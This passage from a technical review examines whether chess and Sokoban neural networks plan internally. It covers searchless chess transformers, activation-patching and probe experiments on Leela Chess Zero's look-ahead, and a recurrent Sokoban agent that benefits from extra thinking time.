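Two smaller experiments bear on what limits the networks. In the first, Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to evaluate each move. A 9-million-parameter network trained on these better labels solved no more puzzles than before (83.3%, against 84.0%), so label quality was probably not what limited it. In the second, they varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was about 80% with 8 layers, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32, whereas a network that unrolled a search across its layers might be expected to keep improving with depth.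 But the deeper networks also had narrower layers, and the 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one, so the results may be too noisy to reveal much about internal search.

On puzzles, the largest transformer nearly matches AlphaZero with 400 simulations. In games it is 171 Elo points weaker, which corresponds to an expected score of about 27% against AlphaZero. The transformer also has about ten times as many parameters as AlphaZero's network, so the comparison doesn't show what a network of the same size can do without search. Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy network, compared with 2,130 for AlphaGo Zero, but the two systems play different games and their searches differ in length.

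Puzzle accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to playing strength. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports a more extreme example, in which a strong chess network was given extra training on puzzles alone. It improved more at tactics than any other version tested but lost roughly 260 Elo points in play.

The best-known result is the largest transformer's rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast) games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Its rating in games mostly against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest the gap may arise because people resign lost games while bots play on, because the two groups seldom meet and so their ratings may not be comparable, and because bots punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Miłosz and colleagues think the evidence doesn't justify the word "grandmaster". Online ratings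 run well above those from in-person tournaments, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where games last hours and the extra time would help a person but not the network.

### Where "searchless" draws the line

Ruoss and colleagues say their program plays without explicit search, meaning that it doesn't examine sequences of moves. But *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts both the state-value and the action-value versions as depth-one search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) similarly describes an agent choosing by value as "emulating a search of depth 1".

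Explicit search includes generating possible futures. The state-value version does this, but only one move ahead. The action-value version lists the legal moves and compares their values, but never generates the positions they lead to. It therefore falls just short of explicit search, although it meets Vendrov's definition, which requires only a comparison of candidates. With equal numbers of examples, the two versions played almost equally well, within 12 Elo points of each other, so the network can apparently account for the effect of a single move without being given the resulting position. Behavioural cloning is the only version that neither tries out moves nor compares them one by one outside the network.

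Each forward pass evaluates one move without access to the results for the others, and ordinary code then picks the move with the highest value. This procedure can't explain how the network values a move whose benefit comes much later. In a mate in four, for example, six half-moves (single moves by one side) remain after the winning side's first move. The program doesn't generate any of them, so a high value for the first move has to be computed within one pass. The network could do this by looking ahead or by recognising a familiar mating pattern.

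### What success on new positions rules out

Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain the results, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training set. Their puzzle results support this. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appear in the training data, and even if the largest network had solved all of those from memory, it would still have solved more than 95% of the others. The overlap is larger for ordinary test games, at 14.7%, mostly because of common openings.

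This rules out a lookup table of whole positions, but not one of partial patterns, because a count of exact matches misses a training position that differs from a puzzle by one irrelevant pawn. It also doesn't rule out heuristics. A network trained on half a billion positions could learn a huge number of heuristics and many of their exceptions.

The paper goes further and suggests that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm, but the experiments show only that it approximates the algorithm's output. The small network that evaluates positions inside Stockfish's search does this too. It was trained on the evaluations of an earlier version of Stockfish and gives reasonable values for new positions. Its designers made it small and fast because the engine runs a separate search that uses it. The 270-million-parameter transformer could be a much better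 evaluator of the same kind.

The puzzles are also less demanding than their long solutions suggest, because the network receives the new position after each correct move and the opponent's reply, so it never has to produce the whole line at once. A network that judges each position well can solve the puzzle one move at a time, and Ruoss and colleagues say that theirs relies entirely on such value estimates. A high puzzle rating doesn't prove that a puzzle requires a long calculation either. Ratings depend on how often people solve each puzzle, and people use patterns too, so a highly rated puzzle may instead have an unusual pattern.

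Sorting the puzzles by the length of the forced line would be more informative. Miłosz and colleagues report that the strong network they started from solved 77% of mates in four in a single pass per move. Heuristics would need to be very good to do this, but they could still explain the result, since mating attacks follow recurring patterns. The best evidence about a network's internal computation comes from experiments on a similar network, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero.

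### Repetition, indecision and blunders

Ruoss and colleagues found several weaknesses in their program's play. Some come from information missing from the network's input, and others from the lack of look-ahead.

A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The network's input describes the current position but not the earlier ones, so its evaluation is the same on the third occurrence as on the first. A planner with this input would have the same problem, because searching forward can't reveal which positions have already occurred. The program therefore checks whether the next move would complete a repetition and, if so, sets that move's value to 50%. But an opponent may be able to force a repetition several moves later, for example with a series of checks. To avoid that, a program needs look-ahead as well as the history of the game.

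The network can also be indecisive when it is winning easily. Every forced mate is labeled 100% in its training data, whether it takes two moves or twenty, and any advantage above about 13 pawns falls into the same top bin. In one game, the 9-million-parameter network could force mate in three with one knight move but played another that led to mate in five, because both had the highest possible value. It may switch to a different winning plan on the next move, and over a long game this can lead to a draw or even a loss.

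Ruoss and colleagues connect this behaviour with the network's lack of memory for its past moves. Memory would help it continue a plan, but a network that searched far enough to find the mates and always chose the shortest wouldn't need memory, because every move would bring it closer to the end. Labels that recorded the number of moves to mate might also help, without giving the network any look-ahead.

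To remedy this, the researchers had the program call Stockfish whenever the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, and play whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The program therefore used some explicit search in the games that earned its Lichess ratings, but only in positions that the network already rated as won.

Tactical blunders are the clearest case of missing look-ahead. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that most of the losses against bots could each be explained by a single tactical blunder. In one game, the network's bishop captured a pawn at the edge of the board. The opponent advanced the neighbouring pawn, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the queen to capture it. The queen's capture was the fourth half-move, counting the bishop's capture as the first, so a full search to that depth would have found it. Knowing the earlier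 moves of the game would not have helped. If the network looks ahead internally, it does so unreliably even over so few moves.

### Shuffled starting positions

In Chess960, also called Fischer Random Chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order that is the same for both sides. The pieces move as usual, and the aim is still checkmate. It is a fair test by the standard used for the small decision trees, because the change is visible in the input and the network's training data included every type of piece.

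In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a new 270-million-parameter transformer on the same positions but used only Stockfish's best moves as targets. Their network therefore chooses a move in a single pass, without evaluating the alternatives separately. They entered it in tournaments against the five weakest settings of Stockfish 17, levels 0 to 4 of 20, and each pair of players played 100 games. The standard games began from known openings. In the Chess960 games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side.

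| Player | Relative Elo, standard chess | Relative Elo, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 205 | 240 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 114 | 169 |
| Stockfish level 2 | −27 | 14 |
| Stockfish level 1 | −126 | −86 |
| Stockfish level 0 | −253 | −227 |
| Transformer | 88 | −110 |

The transformer scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960, and fell from third place to fifth. Its relative rating fell by 198 points, which slightly understates the change because the ratings in each tournament average zero, so a weaker transformer raises the others' ratings. Measured against the average of the five Stockfish levels, the fall is about 237 points. Unfamiliar opening moves can't be the only cause, because the transformer took over only after the first ten moves. It could still apply the rules for moving pieces, since 99.4% of its moves in Chess960 were legal, compared with 99.9% in standard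 chess.

A planner that knows the rules can generate legal continuations from any arrangement of pieces, so its search works as before. Its evaluation function may be less accurate for unusual positions, but the search can correct some of those errors, so its strength should drop only slightly, if at all. Consistent with this, the Stockfish levels kept their order and roughly the same distances from one another. But they are all versions of one engine, so comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal a loss of strength common to them all.

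The drop disappeared on Lichess, where the model was rated 1,550 in standard chess and 1,571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that shuffling the pieces makes people weaker too, because they also rely on patterns and memorized openings. But the two ratings are hard to compare, because the average opponent was rated 1,572 in the standard games and 2,041 in the Chess960 games. Draws, which repetition makes more common, also accounted for 41% of the standard games but 14% of the Chess960 games.

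Ruoss and colleagues had run a smaller test with their 9-million-parameter action-value network. Against bots on Lichess, its rating was 2,054 in standard chess and 1,539 in Chess960. The rating therefore also drops when the program compares every legal move, as one would expect if the evaluations themselves are worse in Chess960.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the original 270-million-parameter network's activations in standard positions. The probes detected knight outposts, which are secure advanced squares for a knight, with 83.6% accuracy on these positions and 72.4% on Chess960 positions. Lomasov and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the network memorized patterns. But the drop could also come from the probes themselves, and the researchers had only 40 Chess960 positions for each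 concept. The experiment also did not measure how well the network plays.

The drop in playing strength is evidence against the idea that the network searches internally using evaluations that work equally well for any arrangement of pieces. Either heuristics tuned to ordinary chess or an internal search that uses evaluations tuned to ordinary chess would produce such a drop. KataGo's explicit search similarly inherits its network's errors about rings.

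### Chess transformers in 2026

More recent networks play better without a tree search and use much less computation. The strongest come from the Leela Chess Zero project, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes their design in detail. The largest one built for playing strength, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters. It was trained on self-play games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 nodes per move, and its policy targets were the move distributions from that search. This is distillation from MCTS, as in AlphaZero, but on a fixed set of games.

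The network differs from the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues mainly in how it represents the board. Each of the 64 squares is a separate input unit, and a component called Geometric Attention Bias adjusts how strongly squares influence one another, depending on the chess position. Two squares at opposite ends of a diagonal can then interact as easily as neighbours, which is useful because bishops move along diagonals. In small test networks, this component added 83 Elo points compared with a standard position encoding. In the next table, the earlier transformer's rating is set at 2,299, its value in the original tournament.

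| Network | Chooses by | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF | policy, one pass | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF | value of each legal move | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Leela's older convolutional network | policy, one pass | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Leela's older convolutional network | value of each legal move | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | value of each legal move | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 |

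Leela-CF's policy is at least as strong as the earlier transformer while using less than a fiftieth of the computation, and it doesn't compare moves one by one. If ratings from the two tournaments are comparable, Leela-CF choosing moves by value is about as strong as AlphaZero using 400 simulations. Monroe and colleagues note that scores on this puzzle set are close to the maximum, so the set no longer distinguishes well between the best networks.

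Imitating a search may not be the best training for a network that will play without one. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the best move for a player that searches isn't always the best for one that doesn't, since a sacrifice, for instance, may win only with an exact follow-up that the network would miss. They let Leela's released Chessformer network play against itself without search and trained it on the outcomes. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%, but its playing strength improved only slightly, if at all.

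Ye and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the next four half-moves from a given position, along with the positions between them. The network revises the whole sequence over 20 steps. With training data from 10,000 games, it chose Stockfish's move in 41% of test positions, compared with 22% for a network trained only on the next move. Predicting the future moves without the positions lowered the figure to 15%. The network looks ahead by design, because it generates a possible future before it moves, but it produces only one line and doesn't compare it with others.

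Tree search still adds a lot of playing strength. When Monroe and colleagues replaced the convolutional network in the full Leela engine with Leela-CF, the engine gained over 100 Elo points, and versions with such networks won several tournaments ahead of Stockfish. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 1,658 for another engine's policy network alone and 3,251 for the same engine with 100,000 searches per move. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added only 137 points, so most of the gain came from the first 10,000.

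## Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero's policy network

A high puzzle score doesn't show whether a network looks ahead, so Jenner and colleagues examined the activations of a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They studied it without the engine's tree search. The network solves Lichess puzzles about as well as the largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. A bot that plays with a slightly smaller Leela policy network has blitz and rapid ratings above 2,600 on Lichess.

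### A network with one token per square

The network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters. Like Leela-CF, it treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input unit, or token. Each square has a list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. At the start, the list describes the piece on the square, general facts such as castling rights, and which other squares a piece could reach from there in one move.

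Squares exchange information mainly through *attention heads*. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of receiving and sending squares. A weight close to 1 means that almost everything the receiving square gets from this head comes from that sender, and a weight of 0 means that none of it does. With 24 heads in each layer, one forward pass computes about 1.5 million weights.

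The policy output scores each move using only two of the 64 lists, one for the square the piece leaves and one for its *target square*, where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers might store future moves in a similar way, in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

The network learned by distillation from MCTS, using the visit counts of searches guided by an earlier Leela network. The original network also took the previous board positions as input. Jenner and colleagues needed to alter positions without inventing a history for each one, so they trained the network further to work without this history. The modified network plays as well as the original.

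### Puzzles that a small network fails

Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so in a line of three moves the player makes the first and third and the opponent makes the second. Their main example is a mate in three such moves. White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. White's queen covers g8, so Black has to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-file. White's rook then mates by moving from d4 to h4.

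The researchers did not expect the network to look ahead in every position, so they selected positions where simple heuristics were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They discarded every puzzle in which the small network assigned more than 10% to any of the player's correct moves, and kept only those in which the large network assigned at least 50% to each of them. The small network also had to assign at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the puzzle had one obvious continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the total. (Cruz, who reused this dataset, reports stricter thresholds, 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply.)

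The probabilities for the later moves come from separate runs of the network, each on the position reached by that point. They show that Leela would play the rook to h4 once the pawn had taken the knight. The experiments test whether the network already represents the rook move during its single pass on the starting position, when it chooses the knight move.

### Altered copies of each puzzle

Activation patching needs a second position to copy activations from. If this were an unrelated puzzle, most activations would differ, and patching almost any of them would disrupt the output. Jenner and colleagues therefore wanted a copy of the original puzzle with one small change that stops the winning move from working, for a reason that is hard to spot.

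For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it lowered Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% while lowering the small network's log-odds for that move by at most 0.2. A drop of 0.2 lowers a probability of 10% to only about 8.3%. They also rejected changes that made the position clearly better for the player, since these often create a different winning move, such as capturing a queen. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

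The altered copy of the knight puzzle differs on h6. That square must be empty for a rook on h4 to check the king on h8, so blocking it prevents the mate two moves after the knight sacrifice.

This procedure focuses the experiments on whatever lets Leela solve puzzles that the small network fails. That could be look-ahead or a better set of heuristics. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as the small network, so it could store many heuristics that the small network could not.

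### Patching the rook's future square

In the first experiment, the researchers patched one square in one layer at a time from the altered copy and measured how far the log-odds of the correct first move fell.

In the knight puzzle, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, patching g6 has the largest effect because the policy output uses g6 to score the knight move. Between these stages, around layer 10, patching h4 has the largest effect, even though no piece moves to h4 until White's second turn. Information about the obstruction seems to travel from h6 to h4 and then to g6. If the network used a simple rule against the knight move when h6 is occupied, the information could have gone directly from h6 to g6.

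The same sequence appears in the averages over the whole dataset. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowers the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's target. That lowers the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50% into 37%. The comparison is demanding because it picks the strongest of 61 squares separately for each puzzle, whereas the line of play determines the third move's target beforehand.

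The target square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect in puzzles where it differs from the first move's target square. This may be because the replies in this dataset are obvious, or because losing information about the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the player's first move look worse. The researchers also don't know why the network seems to store moves on target squares rather than on the squares the pieces leave.

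### A link from h4 to g6

If Leela uses the rook move to choose the knight move, information has to get from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads separately and found one with a much larger average effect than the others, which they call L12H12, for head 12 in layer 12. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

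They then set this one weight to zero. In over 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5; a drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to about 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The head's position in the network is also consistent with the first experiment, where the third move's square mattered most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square mattered most after layer 12.

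The paper describes L12H12 as moving information "backward in time" because the head carries it from the square of a later move to that of an earlier one. In most puzzles, however, removing this link lowers the log odds of the correct move by less than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route by which future moves affect the network's choice.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. The researchers call these *piece-movement heads* because their large attention weights connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between. By inspecting examples, they identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread across the 15 layers. If the third move brings a rook to h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack.

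To test this, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and set to zero all weights that carry information out of that move's target square, except the weight to the square the piece comes from. They kept that weight so that the network could still represent the move itself. In the knight puzzle, this would cut every link from h4 in the rook heads except the one to d4. The experiment used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, where the third move has further consequences to work out.

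In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5. Making the same cuts in the heads for other pieces, or around a random square, had little effect. The network therefore depends on connections that match how the piece would move from a square it has not yet reached. The piece-movement heads probably also have simpler uses, such as detecting which pieces currently attack each other, but those uses wouldn't explain why the future target square matters so much more than a random one.

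These interventions also affect the value output, which shares its layers with the policy output. Ablating L12H12 lowers the log-odds of the estimated win probability by 0.49, so the head contributes to the network's assessment of the position as well as to its choice of move.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The interventions show which activations matter, but not whether the network specifically represents the third move. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. It takes the first move's target square *t*₁ from the policy output and gives every square *y* a score,

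score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c.

Here *h_y* is the list of 768 numbers for square *y*, *h_t₁* is the list for the first move's target square, and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The learned matrices U and V reduce each list to 32 numbers, and *c* is a learned constant. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the third move's target square. A second probe of the same form takes that square and predicts the square the piece moves from.

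In the knight puzzle, the probe compares the activations on g6 with those on all 64 squares and should pick h4. The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy for the target square generally rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of the network with random weights, reaches 15%.

The probe's accuracy on the untrained network measures how well it can predict from the arrangement of pieces alone. This is better than random guessing among 64 squares, which would be right less than 2% of the time, but most of the probe's accuracy on the trained network depends on what Leela has learned. Even then, the probe may partly rely on facts about the present position that only a trained network computes, such as which squares are weak.

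The probe and the patching experiments therefore support each other, but nobody has connected them directly. In a podcast interview (Filan, 2024, *38.3*), Erik Jenner said that removing the direction the probe reads often disrupts the network's play, but that random changes to the activations can do similar damage. A more convincing intervention would add a different future move to the activations and make the network choose the first move that prepares it. Jenner said his team had no such result.

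### Up to the seventh move

Cruz extended these experiments to longer lines and found that the results depend strongly on the type of position. He sorted the puzzles by numbering their target squares in order of first use, so the knight puzzle, with targets g6, g6 and h4, belongs to group 112. The table shows how the effect of patching the third move's target differs between groups.

| Target squares | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the third move's target |
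|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | strong |
| 123 | All three moves end on different squares | moderate |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | weak |

Longer lines show a similar order. Patching the fifth move's target has a strong effect in group 11223, where the player offers two pieces in succession and the opponent takes both. It has almost no effect in group 11233, where the fifth move captures the piece the opponent just moved.

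The seventh move is the player's fourth and the last move of a mate in four. For most groups of seven-move puzzles, patching its target square has a small but measurable effect. A probe predicts that square only slightly better from Leela than from an untrained network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

The selection of puzzles could account for part of this decline. Seven-move puzzles are rarer, so Cruz relaxed the criteria and found about 2,200. Leela had to assign at least 50% probability to the first three moves but not to the later ones, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious to the small network. In some of these puzzles, Leela may expect a different seventh move from the one Cruz was testing for. The results show a weak effect at the seventh move, but they don't establish exactly how far ahead Leela can look.

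The probes can also decode the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves has little direct effect. In one group of five-move puzzles, the probes decode the opponent's second reply less accurately than the player's move after it. This is a little surprising if the network works through the line one move at a time, because an ordinary planner would have to choose the reply before it could reach the later position.

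L12H12 also links the fifth and seventh moves to earlier ones, most strongly in group 112 and in lines that end in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, is more important in some five-move puzzles without a checkmate. Patching individual heads has no strong effect in groups 122 and 123, so any look-ahead there must use a different or more distributed mechanism.

A single mechanism may also work at several depths, since head L12H12 tends to respond to the same arrangement of target squares whether it occurs in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. This partly counters the argument of NicholasKees and janus that a transformer would have to learn a separate copy of each search step in every layer where it needs one. A head applies the same weights to every pair of squares, so it can process several stages of a line at once within a single layer. Cruz reports exceptions, including group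 12334, where the head mainly links the third move to the first instead of responding to the later arrangement.

This process differs from the backup stage of MCTS, which passes an evaluation through every position on the way to the root. In some groups, L12H12 carries information directly from the fifth or seventh move's square to the first move's square. In group 11223, it also carries information from the fifth to the third, and a head one layer later, L13H3, seems to link the third to the first. These heads could pass information back in two steps, but the experiments don't show that the same information passes through both.

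### Two possible lines

Everything so far concerns one line of play, which isn't enough to show search. So Cruz looked for puzzles with two plausible lines, A and B, each with its own first move, reply and third move. Leela had to assign a probability of at least 30% to each first move and, within each line, at least 70% to the reply and to the third move. One line had to be the correct solution, and neither of the player's moves in one line could have the same target square as either of their moves in the other.

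Cruz also excluded solutions that ended in mate, because Leela seems to process these differently, and still required that the puzzle be hard for the small network. Of more than four million Lichess puzzles, 609 passed. For each puzzle, he needed an altered copy in which both first moves were still legal but much less attractive. Patching a single square from that copy could damage one line and leave the other intact.

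The patching results cover four groups of puzzles, 267 in total. Damaging the first move's square in line B consistently made Leela more likely to play the first move of line A, and vice versa. Damaging the third move's square in line B often made the first move of line A more likely too. The network's choice therefore seems to depend on future moves from both lines, including a line it may not play.

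The first of these results is weak evidence of search, because the policy output is a softmax, so its probabilities must add up to 1. If the two first moves have probabilities of 0.45 each and all other moves share 0.10, a patch that lowers the score of B's first move by 1 and changes nothing else raises the probability of A's first move to 0.63. This would happen even if the network had not compared the two lines.

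The result for the third moves is more informative because it suggests that each first move gets support from a later move in its own line. But A could still benefit only through the softmax, because the damage at B's third move lowers the score of B's first move. In the two-line puzzles, L12H12 carries information from the third move to the first within each line, with little exchange between the lines.

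A separate calculation for each line doesn't rule out search. In the network of maxima for the small decision tree, separate units computed the values of the two sides, and only the output layer compared them. Leela's softmax could likewise complete a search if the scores reflected the value of each line's outcome. The patching doesn't show whether they do. The third move could support the first because the network has evaluated the resulting position as good, or because the two moves often occur together in winning attacks.

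An experiment could separate these explanations by making line B's outcome better or worse while keeping its moves the same, for example by varying the value of the piece its third move wins. If the network evaluates and compares the lines, its preference should switch to B when B's outcome becomes better than A's, as the choice in the small tree switched when the patched value passed 3.

Jenner also described an unpublished trial to Filan. In a few puzzles the researchers set up themselves, two different first moves led to much the same mate. When they intervened on one of these moves, Leela's evaluation stayed high, but when they intervened on both, Leela no longer evaluated the position as winning. Jenner compared this to a maximum or a logical "or".

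A planner should produce this pattern, since either winning line is enough, but a network that just adds up features can produce it too when the evaluation is a probability. If two features each add 4 to log-odds that start at −1, the probability of winning is 99.9% with both, 95% with one and 27% with neither, so removing one feature hardly matters. Jenner said they hadn't found a rigorous way to repeat the trial over many puzzles.

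### A line of play or a learned pattern

The network could also choose the knight sacrifice by matching a single pattern learned from many similar games. The pattern would favour a knight move to g6 when the king is on h8, a queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could include exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check. The pattern would have to depend on h4, because the rook needs that square. Patching h4 would then lower the probability of the knight move, and a probe could learn that h4 is associated with g6.

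A detailed pattern of this kind may still count as look-ahead if the activations on h4 represent the rook's arrival there. The objection is stronger against the claim that Leela has a general procedure for working out consequences. A planner that applies the rules for bishop moves can find the blocking move even if its training included no example of a bishop defending this way, whereas a network relying on a stored pattern without that exception would favor the sacrifice.

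The evidence is mixed on how general the network's look-ahead is. One head links future moves to present ones in many different puzzles, a single probe works on puzzles outside its training set, and similar arrangements of squares produce similar effects at several depths. These results make it less likely that the network learned a separate rule for each tactic. But it relies on different heads for mates than for other tactics, and for different arrangements of squares, which suggests that it has learned methods for particular kinds of position.

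A small set of handmade positions also suggests that the methods have limits. Cruz looked for puzzles of type 112 with two different first moves that each force mate on the third move, but found none among the four million on Lichess. When he constructed some, Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in relatively simple positions. A planner that examined every line to a depth of three moves would have found both. The network may have seen few or no such positions in training. There are too few examples to say how often it fails on them.

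Cruz says that his experiments can't determine whether Leela is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. Jenner was similarly cautious in the interview with Filan. The network might start from a desirable checkmate and find a move that prepares it, or it might go through its possible moves and evaluate the best continuation of each. Only the second procedure resembles a chess engine's explicit search, and the experiments don't distinguish the two.

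### How far the results extend

The strongest results come from puzzles in which the first two moves have the same target square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The small network probably finds sacrifices especially difficult, so removing the puzzles it can solve leaves a larger share with sacrifices.

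Jenner and colleagues repeated their analysis on the other 17%, or about 3,800 puzzles. The effects were generally weaker but mostly similar. The exception was head L12H12, where removing the link from the third move to the first did less damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights. This head therefore seems to mainly carry information back from the third move in sacrifices, but may not do so in other puzzles.

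The overlap also means that some effects attributed to the first move's square might really concern the second's. To check this, the researchers took the puzzles where the squares differ and cut the link in L12H12 from the third move's target to the second's. This had even less effect than cutting the link to the first's. The overlap is therefore unlikely to explain the main results, although it still limits how widely they apply.

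Jenner told Filan that in some of the selected puzzles the interventions have no effect at all. The researchers thought they could explain many of the cases they inspected, but he acknowledged that readers might not be convinced. Where the interventions work, they often reduce a probability of 50% or 60% to about 10%, while equally large changes elsewhere in the network have no effect. An average such as 1.88 therefore combines puzzles in which the future move is crucial with others in which it seems not to matter.

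Jenner and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not describe the algorithm that produces the look-ahead, and that they test only one line of play in each puzzle. They chose unusually complex positions, so they can't say how the network combines look-ahead with heuristics in ordinary ones. They add that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do.

The experiments use only puzzles that Leela solves because, when the network fails, the experimenter doesn't know which of many wrong continuations to look for. But without failures for comparison, the experiments can't establish that look-ahead distinguishes the puzzles Leela solves from those it doesn't. In one of Cruz's handmade positions, L12H12 weakly links the squares of two mates, although the network plays neither.

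## A Sokoban network that plans without a planner to imitate

Leela's policy network learned from the results of a search, so any look-ahead inside it may come partly from the planner that produced those results. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, by contrast, learned by trial and error, without a planner or a model of the game. It still stores plans for dozens of moves ahead and revises them before it acts. Researchers have traced part of this process to individual weights, so they can compare the network's components with those of a search algorithm.

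### Pushes that can't be undone

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner can't be moved, and if the corner isn't a target, the player can no longer finish the level. Other mistakes are harder to spot, such as pushing a box onto a target where it blocks another box's path.

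A rule such as "push the nearest box to the nearest target" often works, but it can make a level unsolvable in the first few moves, long before the mistake becomes apparent. Deciding whether a level of arbitrary size has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

Researchers usually train networks on randomly generated 10×10 levels whose outer squares are walls, with four boxes and four targets. The player earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and loses 1 for each box pushed off a target and a small amount for every step.

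### Three layers that run three times per move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed the network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each DRC layer keeps 32 values for every square and updates them mainly from the 3×3 area around that square. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), stacks three layers and runs the stack for three passes, called *ticks*, before each move.

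The network thus has nine sequential layers of computation per move. Its memory carries over to the next move, so a calculation can continue while the agent walks. All ticks use the same weights, so the network could learn a search step once and then repeat it.

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with model-free reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network's value output predicted. The training signal comes only from what happened in the levels the DRC played, unlike AlphaZero's visit counts, which summarise many futures that were never played.

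After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the same generator. A feed-forward ResNet solved 96%, an agent built to simulate futures with a learned model solved 84%, and a recurrent network whose memory doesn't preserve the board's layout solved 74%. The DRC also handled levels with seven boxes after training on levels with four, and its success rate dropped by only 3.5%. These results rule out memorization of levels, but the network could still be using heuristics that work on new ones.

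Explicit search still helps on the hardest levels. A larger DRC solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in 10 hours.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, saying that a planning agent should generalise to new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra thinking time. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly. A perfectly distilled policy network might well have the first two properties, so the third is the most useful for telling explicit search from amortized search.

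### Extra time before the first move

To test for the third property, Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, while the network kept receiving the same position. The share of medium-difficulty levels it solved rose by about 5%. The recurrent network without a board-shaped memory did not improve, so recurrence alone isn't enough to produce the gain.

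In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters for two billion steps. It solved about 77% of medium-difficulty levels without extra time, and six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. The gain shrank slightly with more than 16 extra steps.

The choice of levels matters to this result. Guez and colleagues had created the medium set by keeping only levels that a smaller DRC, with its memory erased at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts. The set therefore favours levels where carrying a calculation from one step to the next might help. A network that already solves 99% of ordinary levels has little room to improve on them.

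The extra time seems to prevent hasty pushes. In levels that the network solved only with six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. In one of these levels, without extra time, the network blocks one box's route while pushing another, but with extra time it moves the boxes in an order that leaves room for all of them. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a level that the network solves with up to 16 extra steps but fails with 32 or more.

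### Walking in circles

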